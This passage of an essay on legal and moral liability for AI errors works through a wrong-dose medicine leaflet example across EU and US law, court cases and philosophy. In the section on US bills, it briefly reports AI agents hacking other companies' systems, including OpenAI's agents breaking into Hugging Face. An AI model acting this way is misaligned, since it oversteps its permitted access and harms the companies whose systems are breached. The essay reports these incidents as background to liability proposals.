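Under Article 13, a manufacturer owes the full amount even if a third party's act or omission combined with the defect to cause the damage, so an editor's carelessness does not reduce what the developer owes. Assuming the model was defective, the developer would owe the patient $1,000,000 even though a jury might assign 70% of the fault to the publisher. Deleting the line about the pharmacist would not reduce that amount either. The developer could seek contribution from the publisher under national law, but this publisher has only $100,000.

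The rule extends to crimes. Recital 55 gives the example of someone who exploits a security flaw in a product, the kind of deliberate wrong that an American court would often treat as a superseding cause. But the product must first be defective, so a developer whose model wrote an accurate leaflet owes nothing when a poisoner changes the dose. Article 13 also applies only if the defect was one of the causes of the damage, so a developer could still argue that the editor's conduct was the only real cause. If national courts accepted that argument readily, they would in effect restore the doctrine of superseding cause.

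Article 13 treats the patient's own fault differently, allowing a court to reduce or reject the claim if the injured person was partly to blame. If the patient had ignored a clear warning on the packet and the court put the patient's share of the blame at 20%, the developer might owe $800,000.

Article 12 covers cases in which several businesses are liable under the directive itself. If a firm builds a leaflet-writing program around the developer's defective model, both are manufacturers, and the patient can collect the full sum from either. If the firm pays, it can usually claim against the developer, unless the developer is a very small software company and the firm has agreed not to. Such an agreement cannot reduce the patient's claim.

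### The AI LEAD Act

On September 29, 2025, U.S. Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced a bill with a similar aim, the *AI LEAD Act* (U.S. Senate, 2025). It would treat AI systems as products and let injured people sue developers in federal court. Three of its four grounds for suing are careless design, careless failure to warn and a broken promise about the product. The fourth is strict liability for a system in a "defective condition unreasonably dangerous" when someone uses or misuses it in a foreseeable way. Under it, a developer would be liable even if it had taken all possible care.

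The bill uses "deployer" for anyone who uses or operates an AI system, so the leaflet's publisher is one. A deployer becomes liable as a developer if it substantially modifies the system or intentionally misuses it contrary to its intended use. A modification is substantial if it is deliberate, it alters the system's purpose, function, design or use, and the developer neither authorized nor reasonably anticipated it. Editing a leaflet doesn't change the system, and using the system to write one isn't misuse unless the developer intended the system for something else. If the developer hasn't specified an intended use, the court infers one from the developer's target market and how the developer distributed the system.

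If the patient harmed by the leaflet sued both companies under the bill, and the developer was able to pay, the court would have to dismiss the publisher on request. The developer would then owe the whole $1,000,000, even though the publisher skipped the dose check and deleted the safeguard. This is nearly the opposite of the view that the editor's act ends the developer's liability. The patient could probably still sue the publisher for negligence under state law, which the bill displaces only where the two conflict. The developer could also argue that the publisher's conduct broke the causal link, since the bill still requires the defect to be a "proximate cause" of the harm.

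If the developer is insolvent or beyond the court's reach, the deployer may have to pay instead. A publisher that carefully checked the dose and still missed the error could then owe $1,000,000 for a mistake made by a bankrupt developer's model. The bill would let the publisher seek repayment from the developer, but a bankrupt developer could repay little. It gives developers no similar right to recover money from a careless publisher.

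The act is also confusingly drafted for cases where both parties have violated it. Each may be jointly and severally liable for "the portion of harm" that its own conduct caused, which mixes joint and several liability with several liability. Congress would need to choose between them, because the choice makes a $600,000 difference to the leaflet patient.

The bill was still in committee in June 2026, according to PolicySoup's legislative tracking page, *AI LEAD Act*. More recent proposals respond to incidents in which AI agents broke into other companies' computers. At a hearing on September 30, Hawley summarized the principle as "if you break it, you pay for it," according to Liu (2026) in *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*. Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*, reports that Hawley and Senator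 Chris Murphy then introduced a bill to make the developers and operators of AI agents liable for hacking. Because that bill addresses hacking, it would not help the leaflet patient. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) describes Hawley as at odds with much of his party and the White House on AI regulation. A House Democrat has also circulated a draft that would make it easier for people harmed by AI to sue developers, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*.

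### The liability directive that the EU withdrew

The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive in 2022 and withdrew it in 2025 as part of a drive to simplify EU law. The directive would have kept liability based on fault, but helped people suing for negligence by letting courts order disclosure about high-risk AI systems and presume, under certain conditions, that a defendant's fault had caused an AI's harmful output. It would also have covered some harms that the product directive leaves out, such as discrimination.

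The leaflet patient would have gained little from it. Its preamble excluded cases in which an AI only gave information or advice and a person then decided what to do, on the grounds that a human decision is no harder to trace than usual. Most edited drafts fit that description. The reasoning is fair when applied to the publisher, but it does not help a patient who needs to prove what the developer did wrong.

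Members of the European Parliament disputed the withdrawal on October 22, 2026. *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Alex Agius Saliba, a Socialist, called it "a big mistake". Kim van Sparrentak, a Green, wanted a new liability act that would also cover testing and development. She compared harmful AI to an exploding phone charger, which nobody would call innovative. Arba Kokalari of the center-right replied that the EU already has a full rulebook in the AI Act. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) reports that the Commission's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, has also called the AI Act sufficient for autonomous agents. But the split isn't strictly along party lines. Risto Uuk of the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, a guest on Jahangir's podcast, lists Axel Voss, a center-right member, among those who see gaps in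 the law.

Kokalari's answer addresses a different problem, because the AI Act sets rules for companies and lets regulators fine them but does not compensate injured people. The Act could help them indirectly, since a court applying the product directive may presume that a product is defective if it breaks a relevant safety rule. Van Sparrentak's charger is also an imperfect comparison, at least for edited drafts, because a charger injures people directly, without a publisher in between, and nobody could describe its explosion as information.

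According to Stanciuc, who cites Politico, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has suggested a liability framework for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks on their own. He reportedly raised the idea after OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face. This secondhand account of a narrow proposal doesn't show that Altman supports strict liability for ordinary mistakes, such as a wrong dose in a draft.

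### Strict liability or a stronger law of negligence

The law professor Gabriel Weil makes one of the best-known academic cases for strict liability in *Closing the AI Accountability Gap*, forthcoming in the *Oregon Law Review*. To win a negligence claim, an injured person usually has to identify a reasonable precaution that the developer failed to take. Weil worries that nobody may know of a precaution that makes an advanced AI system safe. A developer could then follow every accepted practice, release a dangerous system and owe nothing. Weil would treat developing such systems as an abnormally dangerous activity, like blasting with explosives, whose harms people must pay for even if they were careful. He would also allow punitive damages when a smaller harm could easily have been a catastrophe, since no company could pay for an actual catastrophe.

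Porcaro (2026), in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let’s Treat It That Way*, makes a similar argument about attacks on digital infrastructure, a risk he thinks developers cannot fully remove. Neither argument applies easily to the leaflet. American courts generally reserve this kind of strict liability for activities that remain highly dangerous despite reasonable care and are not in common use. Asking a chatbot to draft a leaflet is now very common, and $350 of testing would have removed much of the danger. The patient would do better to argue that the model is a defective product.

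Ramakrishnan objects that strict liability ignores the benefits a model brings to people who never pay the developer. An accurate leaflet protects its readers, but the developer earns only its fee from the publisher. If the developer must pay for every injury but collects only part of the benefit, it may decide to block questions about medicines, and patients would lose accurate leaflets as well as faulty ones. Under negligence law, the developer could keep answering these questions without being liable for injuries, as long as it took reasonable care.

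That objection is serious for a model that does much more good than its price reflects. It is weaker if the publisher would have looked up the dose and written an equally good leaflet without AI. Supporters of strict liability can also answer that society has better ways to reward useful products than making one injured patient cover the cost.

Ramakrishnan would still change negligence law in the patient's favor. His malfunction rule is close to what most of the judges did for Escola. The patient could show the jury the AI draft without an expert to explain what the developer should have done. In a stronger version, the developer would have to prove that it had been careful. Either version would help a patient whose developer had been careless but who couldn't prove it. Unlike strict liability, it would not help a patient whose developer had been careful. In the table above, that patient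 would still collect $100,000 if the publisher was careless and nothing if it was not.

He also objects that a developer that may have to pay for harm its model causes has a reason not to look for the model's dangers or disclose them. This objection applies to liability in general, and it seems at least as serious for negligence as for strict liability, because a patient could use an internal test showing that the model confuses doses to prove carelessness. Under strict liability, the developer owes the same compensation whether or not it ran the test, so it has more reason to run it and fix the model. Which rule makes developers more careful overall is a question for economic models as well as legal argument.

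Kahn warns that strict liability might also curtail open-source development and push AI companies into their customers' businesses. A developer that pays for the harm from every bad leaflet might, for instance, hire its own pharmacists and sell finished leaflets. Patients might be safer, but small publishers would face a powerful new competitor.

The American Law Institute's *Civil Liability for Artificial Intelligence*, a project announced in 2024, will propose principles for courts and legislatures. Mark Geistfeld, one of its two lead drafters, explained that too few cases had been decided to write a restatement of the law. The project covers only bodily injury and property damage, so it would include the overdose but not defamation. The other lead drafter is Ramakrishnan, which suggests that arguments for negligence will be considered sympathetically, but the Institute has not publicly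 committed itself to either side.

Articles featured on the project's website differ on strict liability. *Recovering Strict Products Liability for the Age of AI* criticizes the Institute's own Third Restatement for treating a product malfunction as a departure from the intended design. That definition suits a cracked bottle but not a language model, since every copy of the model may confuse the same doses. A test based on what consumers expect would fit better. *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms* argues that the usual case for strict liability overlooks how much such liability would add to the cost of compensating people through insurance. If so, spreading the leaflet losses would cost more than $100 a job, because the premium would also have to cover the insurer's expenses and lawyers' fees.

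In *Untangling AI Liability*, Abraham and Sharkey doubt that one rule can work for all of AI. They argue that courts can apply much of existing tort law without understanding what happens inside a model, because courts can judge whether a company acted reasonably or a product's design was defective. They would apply negligence, product liability, strict liability or special legislation, depending on the use and the harm.

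This is sensible for technologies as different as self-driving cars and chatbots, but it is harder to apply when the same model does many jobs. A court might apply product liability to a program sold for writing medicine leaflets and negligence to a general chatbot that runs on the same model. The patient's claim over the leaflet would then depend on which one the publisher used, a choice the patient had no part in and probably didn't know about.

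## The view that developers should be protected when a user takes over the work

Supporters of a legal shield would protect a developer, even a careless one, once a competent user has taken over a draft. This is nearly the opposite of strict liability, which would make a developer pay for errors that it took every reasonable care to prevent. A finding of superseding cause may leave the patient in the same position as a shield would, but a jury usually makes that finding late in a lawsuit and on the facts of one case. A shield sets its conditions in advance, so a developer can rely on them when it decides what its model may write about.

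### Why a developer might deserve protection

A developer cannot read billions of answers the way a publisher can read every leaflet it prints, and wouldn't know what most users meant to do with them. The US Supreme Court accepted a related argument in *Smith v. California* (1959), when it struck down a Los Angeles ordinance that punished booksellers for stocking obscene books whose contents they didn't know. The Court reasoned that booksellers under such a rule would stock only books they had inspected, and the public would lose lawful books as well.

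Ramakrishnan fears that strict liability would lead developers to block questions about medicines. Negligence law could have a similar effect, because almost any error looks easy to test for once it has hurt somebody. Even a hospital pharmacist who checks every line would then have no drafting tool, because a publisher had failed to check its drafts.

The pharmacist is also trained to catch a wrong dose, owes patients a duty to catch it, and can lose their license for failing to do so. The developer knows nothing about the particular patient. On this view, a professional who signs the work has agreed to answer for it.

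The argument about numbers is weaker than it looks, though. Nobody expects the developer to read each leaflet, but it can test the model on doses before release, and one correction then protects every later user. This makes the developer different from a bookseller, who can't make such corrections and didn't write the books.

### The learned-intermediary rule

Supporters of protecting developers often point to American law on prescription drugs. A manufacturer normally has to warn the people who use its product, but under the learned-intermediary rule, the maker of a prescription drug meets that duty by adequately warning the doctor, who weighs the risks for each patient and decides what to pass on. If the doctor ignores a clear warning about kidney disease, the patient's claim is against the doctor.

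The rule covers only warnings, so a company that ships a contaminated batch is still liable for it, no matter how expert the doctor is. A wrong dose in an AI draft seems closer to a contaminated batch than to a side effect listed on the label. The warning also has to be specific. A pharmacist learns about as much from "This model can make mistakes" as a doctor would from "this drug may have side effects."

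The comparison works best when the danger depends on something only the professional knows. If the draft gave the correct standard dose and the pharmacist handed the draft to a patient who needed a lower dose because of poor kidney function, the developer would have a good case for protection. The developer has a weaker case in the leaflet example, because the weekly schedule is the same for every reader and the developer could have checked it as easily as anyone.

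Courts also drop the rule when no doctor really stands between the company and the patient. In *Reyes v. Wyeth Laboratories* (1974), a nurse at a Texas clinic gave a baby a polio vaccine without any doctor assessing the child, who later developed polio. A federal appeals court held that the manufacturer should have made sure a warning reached the parents.

### The RISE Act

In June 2025, Senator Cynthia Lummis of Wyoming proposed the *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise Act of 2025* (U.S. Congress, 2025), or RISE Act, which would make a developer immune from civil liability for its model's errors when a "learned professional" uses the model to provide professional services to a client. Lummis denies that this is "blanket immunity" and stresses that professionals still have a duty to verify what a model gives them (Office of Senator Cynthia Lummis, *Lummis Introduces AI Legislation to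 Foster Development & Strengthen Professional Responsibility*, 2025).

To qualify, the developer must publish a model card and a model specification before release and keep both current. The model card describes the training data, tests, performance, intended uses and limitations. The model specification contains the instructions that shape the model's behavior, including any that users can't see. The developer may black out trade secrets unrelated to safety if it explains each redaction in writing. It must also give professionals clear documentation of the model's known limitations, known ways of failing and suitable uses.

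The immunity does not cover recklessness or willful misconduct. What it removes is mainly liability for carelessness.

A developer has 30 days to update its documents after it releases a new version or discovers a new and material way the model fails. Suppose it discovers the weekly/daily confusion on March 1 and tells nobody. A patient hurt on March 20 has no claim unless the developer's silence was reckless. A patient hurt on April 10 may have a claim, but must show that the missing update led to the injury. That claim may fail if the pharmacist never read the documents.

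The bill's definition of "error" is also odd. Part of it covers false or incomplete output "that a reasonable developer could foresee would cause harm". Read literally, this gives the developer immunity for errors it should have foreseen and may leave out those it couldn't have. A separate clause partly fills that gap by covering any failure at a task the product represents itself as able to perform.

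In June 2026, six months after the bill was due to take effect, PolicySoup's *S. 2081 (119th) Bill Overview* still listed it as in committee. VentureBeat's *Senator's RISE Act would require AI developers to list training data* predicted that industry lobbyists would seek wider redactions and public-interest groups would seek shorter deadlines.

### Applying the RISE Act to the leaflet

The RISE Act would not protect the developer in the leaflet case, even if the developer's disclosures were perfect. The table compares the publisher with a licensed pharmacist who uses the same model to write leaflets for the pharmacy's own customers. The last row assumes several liability and a 30% fault share.

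| Question | The leaflet's publisher | The pharmacist |
|---|---|---|
| Is the user a licensed individual bound by professional standards? | No, it is a company with no such license | Yes |
| Is there a client who engages and relies on that professional? | No, the patient only read a leaflet | Yes, probably the customer |
| Can the developer be immune? | No | Yes, if it made the disclosures and was not reckless |
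| What does a careless developer owe the patient? | $300,000 | $0 if immune |

The case is harder when a publisher hires a pharmacist to approve the leaflet. The pharmacist's client is then the publisher, and the patient has no relationship with either. But the immunity covers civil liability for the error no matter who sues, so the patient could lose a claim against the developer because of an arrangement between two other parties. The developer would first have to show that the pharmacist had "used" the model, a term the bill does not define, and had not merely corrected a draft that the publisher obtained from it.

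The bill also does not require the professional to carry insurance. If the pharmacist had only $100,000, the patient would bear $900,000 of the loss, just as if a court had found a superseding cause.

### The Illinois bill on catastrophic harm

Illinois considered a different kind of protection in 2026. Senate Bill 3444, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, would have protected developers of the largest models from liability for "critical harms". The bill defined these as the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in property damage, through either a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or conduct by the model that would be a crime if a person did it and that occurred with "no meaningful human intervention". To qualify, a developer would have had to publish a safety protocol, follow it before release, and publish a report on its risk assessments.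 It would have lost the protection if it caused the harm intentionally or recklessly.

The leaflet case is far outside the Illinois bill's scope because it involves one injured patient, no weapon and a human editor. The usual argument for protecting developers is also a poor defense of the bill, because it relies on a trained person taking over the work, and part of the bill's protection applies only when no person meaningfully intervened. A supporter would have to defend that part on other grounds, such as the risk that one disaster could bankrupt a company that had followed sound safety practices.

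OpenAI supported the bill, according to PPC Land's *OpenAI backs Illinois bill shielding AI firms from mass casualty liability* (2026). The bill made little progress, and the legislative record in Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026) ends on May 22, when it went back to the committee that assigns bills. In July, Illinois enacted another bill, SB 315, which imposes duties to disclose safety practices, report serious incidents and undergo independent audits, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Amendments made clear that SB 315 creates no civil liability, as CNHI's *Illinois bill regulating powerful AI models advances* reports, so it gives injured people no new claim. It also doesn't protect developers from liability as SB 3444 would.

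### Section 230 and who wrote the words

Under Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which Congress passed in 1996, American courts may not treat a provider or user of an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that came from "another information content provider". That term covers anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing the information. A website is therefore protected when a stranger posts a comment, unless the website helped create it.

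The leading case on partial creation is *Fair Housing Council v. Roommates.com* (2008). The site matched people looking for roommates and required them to state their sex, their sexual orientation and whether they would live with children. A federal appeals court held that a site helps develop unlawful content if it "contributes materially" to what makes it unlawful. The site had no immunity for its required questions or for a search system that used the answers. It did have immunity for whatever users wrote in an open comment box. (It eventually won the case anyway, because the court later decided that housing discrimination law did not reach the choice of a roommate.)

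The court also said that a site may correct a user's spelling or trim a message and keep its immunity. But if the site deletes "not" from a sentence saying that someone did not steal a painting, it has helped to create the libel and loses its immunity.

To claim Section 230 immunity for the leaflet, the developer has to argue that somebody else provided the wrong dose. The publisher asked only for a leaflet and the model composed the dangerous sentence, so the model's contribution to the danger could hardly be more material. The developer could reply that a model recombines what other people wrote, as a search engine does when it shows an extract, but an extract has an identifiable source, and the false sentence may appear nowhere in the training data. Ron Wyden and Chris Cox, who wrote Section 230, have both said that it does not cover generative AI.

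The developer has a stronger case if the publisher pasted in its own leaflet, which already contained the wrong dose, and asked the model to fix the grammar. In that case, the publisher wrote the dangerous text and the model was used only to copyedit it.

Section 230 might work against the developer, because it also protects users. In *Batzel v. Smith* (2003), the same appeals court held that the editor of an online newsletter had not become the creator of an email by selecting it and making small changes. A publisher that posted the leaflet online could try the same argument about the AI draft. The argument would probably fail, because the publisher commissioned the text and issued it as its own advice, but if it succeeded, the developer would be the only author.

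### The free-speech argument

Developers also argue that the First Amendment limits liability for what a model writes. Even if a model has no right to speak, its users have a right to receive information, and damages awards can suppress information as effectively as a ban.

*Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991) gives this argument some support. Two people relied on an encyclopedia of mushrooms, ate what they had picked, and needed liver transplants. A federal appeals court refused to hold the book's American publisher liable, partly because a duty to verify every book would discourage publishers from sharing ideas. But that publisher had neither written nor edited the book, so its position was not quite the same as that of the developer, whose model composed the leaflet's text, or the leaflet's publisher, which rewrote it. The court also distinguished books from aeronautical charts, which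 other courts had treated as products, and suggested that software that fails to do its job might be treated as a product too.

In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a case about a boy's suicide, the judge was not prepared at an early stage to treat the chatbot's output as speech, though she let the company raise its users' free-speech rights. Even if courts later treat AI output as speech, developers could still be liable, because American law allows damages for defamation, usually on proof of fault. The free-speech argument is therefore a much stronger defense against strict liability than against claims of carelessness.

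### Walters v. OpenAI

A Georgia court applied those fault rules to a model in May 2025. Frederick Riehl, who edited a gun website, asked ChatGPT to summarize a lawsuit from a link. It replied that it couldn't open links, but after further attempts it produced a summary that falsely accused Mark Walters, a radio host, of embezzlement. Riehl suspected an error and confirmed it within 90 minutes. Walters sued OpenAI for defamation, and Judge Tracie Cason ruled for the company before trial.

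The judge's first reason was that nobody in Riehl's position would have taken the summary as fact. In *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, Goldman quotes her pointing to OpenAI's repeated disclaimers and Riehl's own experience of ChatGPT making things up. Her second reason was that Walters had not proved fault. He offered no evidence of what a reasonable company would have done differently, and she rejected the idea that releasing a model known to make mistakes is careless in itself, because she thought that would amount to strict liability. As a public figure, Walters also had to show that OpenAI knew the statement was false or recklessly ignored the possibility, and he could not. Finally, he admitted that he had suffered no actual damages. The ABA Journal explains that he could not get punitive damages either, because he had not asked for a correction or retraction.

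AEI's *Outcome in Precedent-Setting Libel Case Against OpenAI is Good Public Policy* (2025) praises the result for encouraging developers to warn users and reduce errors, and for encouraging journalists to verify facts. According to the paper, someone defamed by a newspaper that copied an AI's false statement would probably fare better suing the newspaper than suing the developer.

The ruling would help the leaflet's developer much less than this suggests. Riehl did what an editor should do, so the falsehood went no further. In the leaflet case, the publisher believed the wrong dose, and the patient never saw a disclaimer. The patient also has a $1,000,000 injury and can name a specific precaution, testing on dosing questions, which Walters never did. Goldman thinks the weakness of Walters's claim limits its lessons for later cases. He also points out that if disclaimers are enough to defeat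 liability, such lawsuits are over, and that a company as large as OpenAI more or less sets the industry standard by which courts would judge it.

The Munich Regional Court gave such warnings less weight in May 2026. Two publishers had complained about false statements in the AI summaries that appear above Google's search results. Google answered that most users know not to trust AI blindly, according to PC Gamer's *Google claims most users know information generated with AI should not be*, but the court issued an injunction against the company.

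### Courts that hold the operator responsible

The same Munich court had already considered whether a prompt makes the user responsible. GEMA, which collects royalties for German songwriters, showed that ChatGPT reproduced much of the lyrics of nine songs in response to simple requests. OpenAI argued that the user was responsible for the copying. In *Unzulässige Vervielfältigung durch Memorisierung von Werken im und durch KI-Sprachmodell* (LG München I, 2025), the court rejected this because OpenAI had chosen the training data and designed and trained the models, while the prompts specified none of the content. It accepted that control might pass to a user who deliberately provokes an infringing answer, but held that merely typing a prompt does not make the user the one who copies.

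In July 2026 the court applied this reasoning to Suno, a music generator. GEMA's staff and lawyers had entered the original lyrics, a style and the title, but no melody, harmony or rhythm (LG München I, 2026). They submitted one prompt 176 times. Suno argued that the prompts were complex and aimed at infringement, but the court found them simple and open-ended, as Simmons & Simmons' *GEMA v Suno AI* (2026) explains. That seems generous to GEMA, which supplied all the words of a song and picked the closest matches, but the tune must have come from something other than the prompts, which didn't contain it.

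Neither decision is final. Reed Smith's *GEMA notches a second transatlantic AI copyright win in Germany* (2026) listed the OpenAI case as pending in the Munich Court of Appeals in August, and Suno could still appeal.

Chinese courts have divided responsibility differently in cases about Ultraman, a Japanese superhero. In a Guangzhou case from February 2024, the claimant itself had entered the prompts that produced the images, as Bird & Bird's *Liability of AI Service Providers for Copyright Infringement* notes. The court still found that the platform's images infringed the rights to copy and adapt the character, according to HFG's *Ultraman defeats AI generated copies*.

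The user did more in a Hangzhou case, uploading Ultraman pictures and training a LoRA (a small add-on that teaches an image model a particular character or style), according to Chambers' *Trade Marks and Copyright 2026* (2026). CMS's *Shanghai Xinchuanghua Cultural Development Co. Ltd. v Hangzhou Shuimu Intelligent Technology Co* reports the platform's argument that it supplied a neutral tool and that users had chosen the training pictures. The court held the platform liable for contributing to the user's infringement and awarded 30,000 yuan, a tenth of what the claimant wanted, as Hogan Lovells reports. The claimant appealed, and in December 2024 the higher court also found the platform liable, because it should have known about the infringing training and had not taken effective steps to prevent it, according to Chambers' *Intellectual Property 2026* (2026).

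In November 2025, a Shanghai court held a user, but not the platform, liable for AI-generated pictures of Medusa, a character from a Chinese fantasy series. The user had trained a LoRA to make the pictures and had to pay 50,000 yuan, according to OECD's *Shanghai Court Rules User Liable for AI-Generated Copyright Infringement* (2025). Chambers explains that the platform had a complaints system and copyright terms in its user agreement, and that nothing showed it was at fault.

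These are copyright cases, and none involved an editor who reviewed a draft for factual errors. But they support a useful distinction between harmful content from the user and harmful content from the model. The leaflet's publisher made an open request and the model supplied the dose, so the Munich reasoning would attribute that dose to the developer. It would not settle who should pay after the publisher had adopted the dose. The Shanghai platform's precautions would not help the patient much either, because a complaints system can't undo an overdose.

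### What a shield should require in return

If legislators want to protect developers because professionals can check the work, they should at least require developers to tell professionals what to check. A useful disclosure would give error rates by subject. For example, if tests showed that the model got the dosing schedule wrong in one of every 200 leaflets about once-weekly medicines, a pharmacist who knew this would check the schedule first. The RISE Act calls for performance metrics and known failure modes, but its standard for the model card is what other companies publish, and it does not specifically require dosing tests. A law that protects developers should require testing as well as disclosure, because a developer that never tests doses has no dosing errors to disclose.

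Developers also shouldn't disclose errors instead of fixing them. In the leaflet example, six patients are injured in every 10,000 jobs when a careful editor works with an untested model, and one when the developer is careful too. A developer that discloses a known dosing error without fixing it may have given pharmacists fair warning, but five more patients per 10,000 jobs are hurt than necessary. A legislature could limit the shield to errors that the developer could not have fixed at reasonable cost. Developers would object, correctly, that this brings back most of negligence law.

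Legislators could also require the professional to have enough insurance to cover the patient's loss before the developer is protected, which would matter more to the patient in the leaflet example than any model card.

When the user isn't a professional, most of the case for protecting the developer no longer applies. A person who uses AI to draft medicine instructions for an elderly neighbor has no license to lose and may not know that some medicines are taken weekly. As with the vaccine in *Reyes*, no trained person stands between the product and the person it can hurt, so the developer should have to put a specific warning in the draft or build a model that gets the dose right. Pearson's proposed "negligence shield" would excuse careless users of AI. If a legislature adopted it and also protected careless developers from claims over ordinary users' drafts, the neighbor would have nobody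 to sue.

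## Whether moral responsibility divides into shares

The five legal views disagree about who should pay the patient, and most of them rest partly on a claim about blame. Supporters of several liability, for example, say the developer should answer for its own wrong and not for the publisher's. This is easiest to picture if the blame for the overdose is a fixed total. If the publisher deserves 70% of it, only 30% is left for the developer, and anything that adds to the publisher's blame reduces the developer's.

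The philosopher Michael Zimmerman rejected this picture in "Sharing Responsibility" (1985). In his view, another person's guilt does not reduce yours. The developer and the publisher could then both be fully to blame for the same overdose. If the publisher behaved worse, it would deserve more blame, but the developer wouldn't deserve any less.

Criminal law seems to agree with Zimmerman, since two people who commit a murder together don't serve half a sentence each. Treating blame as a fixed sum also has the strange consequence that a developer could make itself less blameworthy, without testing its model any better, by selling to publishers who are more careless.

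Still, many people find the idea of a fixed sum natural. In *Causal Proportions and Moral Responsibility* (2017), Sara Bernstein imagines a hundred assassins who each press a button that alone would kill the victim. Many people feel that each assassin is less responsible because there are so many of them, although each did what a lone killer would have done. The philosopher Alex Kaiserman calls this the "pie fallacy", the mistake of treating responsibility as a pie, so that each person's share shrinks as more people are involved.

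### Whether causes come in degrees

Responsibility might still divide into shares if people deserve blame in proportion to how much they contributed to a harm, and if contributions come in amounts. Bernstein tests this idea with a puzzle about two assassins who don't know about each other and shoot the same man. In one version, either bullet alone would have killed him. In the other, he is so hardy that it takes both bullets to kill him. The assassins intend and do the same things in both versions, so the question is whether the victim's hardiness changes how responsible each of them is.

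The answer depends on what it means to cause a death. If it means doing what is needed to kill someone, each assassin did all of it to the ordinary man but only part of it to the hardy one. If it means making a difference to whether someone dies, each assassin was more of a cause of the hardy man's death, because he would have survived if either had not shot, while the ordinary man would have died anyway. Bernstein sees no principled way to choose between these two meanings.

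She also argues that no leading theory of causation measures amounts of causation in the way that dividing moral responsibility would require. A theory that measures transferred energy would count a soldier who dances on a launch button as more of a cause than one who presses it. The but-for test gives only a yes or a no. A third theory measures how much small changes in an act would alter the result, but it would rank a scientist who put a missile on its pad for testing as more of a cause than the politician who launched it.

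The leaflet resembles the case of the hardy man, because the overdose needed both a wrong dose in the draft and a missed check. Kaiserman thinks causal contribution comes in degrees, and that people who jointly cause a harm are each only partly responsible for it. On his view, a person can be partly responsible even when nobody else is to blame. If the second bullet had come from a gun that went off by accident, the one remaining assassin would be no more responsible than before. Hoffmann-Kolss and Rolffs, in *Graded Causation and Moral Responsibility*, also defend proportional responsibility, and would measure a cause by how close it came to being enough to produce the harm on its own.

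Kaiserman would apply this to tort law, so that wrongdoers pay only to the degree that their wrongdoing contributed to causing the loss. For the leaflet, the result is close to several liability. But suppose the publisher is blameless because its reference book contained the same wrong dose. On Kaiserman's reasoning, the developer might still owe the patient only part of the loss, because the misprint also helped cause the harm, whereas defenders of joint and several liability assume the developer owes everything. Kaiserman's view is consistent but hard on the patient, who could be left to bear the rest of the loss.

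It is also hard to decide what counts as a cause and what is only background. Kaiserman says that we treat normal facts as background, and "normal" can mean either usual or proper. If publishers usually skip the check, the missed check could be background, and the developer's error was enough to cause the overdose. But if we go by what publishers ought to do, the missed check is a second cause, and the developer only contributed. We would therefore have to judge the publisher morally before we could measure the developer's contribution.

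### Helping someone else do wrong

Theories of complicity explain when a person answers for a wrong that somebody else commits. Christopher Kutz, in *Complicity* (2000), holds people accountable for what a group does if they intentionally take part in it, even if their own part made no difference. He discusses the bombing of Dresden in 1945, in which so many planes took part that no single crew changed the outcome much. Kutz holds each crew accountable because it joined the raid on purpose.

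Chiara Lepora and Robert Goodin set a different test in *On Complicity and Compromise* (2013). Helpers can be complicit without sharing the wrongdoer's aim if they contributed voluntarily and knew, or should have known, that they were contributing to a wrong. How much blame they deserve depends on how bad the wrong was, how much they contributed, how responsible they were for their own act, and whether they shared the wrongdoer's aim. One of their main cases is the aid agencies that fed Rwandan refugees after the 1994 genocide, in camps that some of the killers controlled. The agencies wanted to save lives but knew that the killers were taking some of the aid. Lepora and Goodin accept that contributing to a wrong can sometimes be the right choice overall.

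A developer may know that someone among its millions of users could alter an accurate leaflet to poison people. On Kutz's principle, the developer isn't complicit, because it never intended to take part in a poisoning. Lepora and Goodin's test would probably clear it too, or nearly so, because an accurate leaflet gives a poisoner almost nothing beyond the official product information.

The two accounts lead to different conclusions when a leaflet-writing service learns that someone is using a stolen account to change doses and leaves the account active. The service still doesn't want anyone poisoned, so Kutz's principle does not make it a participant, though he could blame it for its own negligence. For Lepora and Goodin, it is clearly complicit. Their test suits AI companies better, because a company almost never wants its product misused, and a test requiring a shared aim would excuse it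 nearly every time.

The law can be harsher on helpers than either account. In *Against Accomplice Liability*, Kaiserman (2021) quotes an English statute of 1861 under which anyone who aids a serious crime faces trial and punishment "as a principal offender". He argues for abandoning accomplice liability.

Complicity adds little to the original leaflet case, because both companies were careless in their own right and the developer did not help the publisher carry out a deliberate wrong. The developer is to blame for supplying an untested model, whatever the publisher did later. Complicity would matter more if the developer had advertised its leaflets as ready to print, because it would then have encouraged the publisher to skip the check.

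### The responsibility gap

Some philosophers have the opposite worry, that nobody will deserve the blame. Andreas Matthias argued this in *The responsibility gap* (2004). People traditionally hold the manufacturer or operator of a machine responsible for what it does. But a machine that learns can behave in ways that neither can predict, even in principle, and it seems unfair to blame people for what they could not predict. Matthias concluded that society must either stop using such machines, which he thought unrealistic, or live with harms for which no one is responsible. Blaming the machine wouldn't help, because it can't suffer a punishment or learn from one the way a person can.

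The usual reply is that a responsibility gap exists only when no one has done wrong, and in the leaflet case both the developer and the publisher did. The developer could not have predicted the wrong dose in this particular draft, but testing would have revealed that its model confused weekly and daily doses. Similarly, a dairy can know that dirty tanks will make people ill without knowing which customers. The publisher didn't need to predict anything, because the dose was already on its screen. Editing weakens Matthias's argument considerably, because a person can read the unpredictable output before anyone relies on it.

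In 2023, The Irish Times reported Matthias's view that closing the responsibility gap means tackling companies like Google and Apple.

His argument applies better to the one job in 10,000 that injures a patient even though both companies took care. Nobody deserves blame for that injury. But this problem may not be specific to AI, because properly made medicines also injure some patients even when every doctor and pharmacist has done their job. The patient may still deserve compensation, and strict liability would provide it without requiring anyone to be at fault.

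### The moral crumple zone

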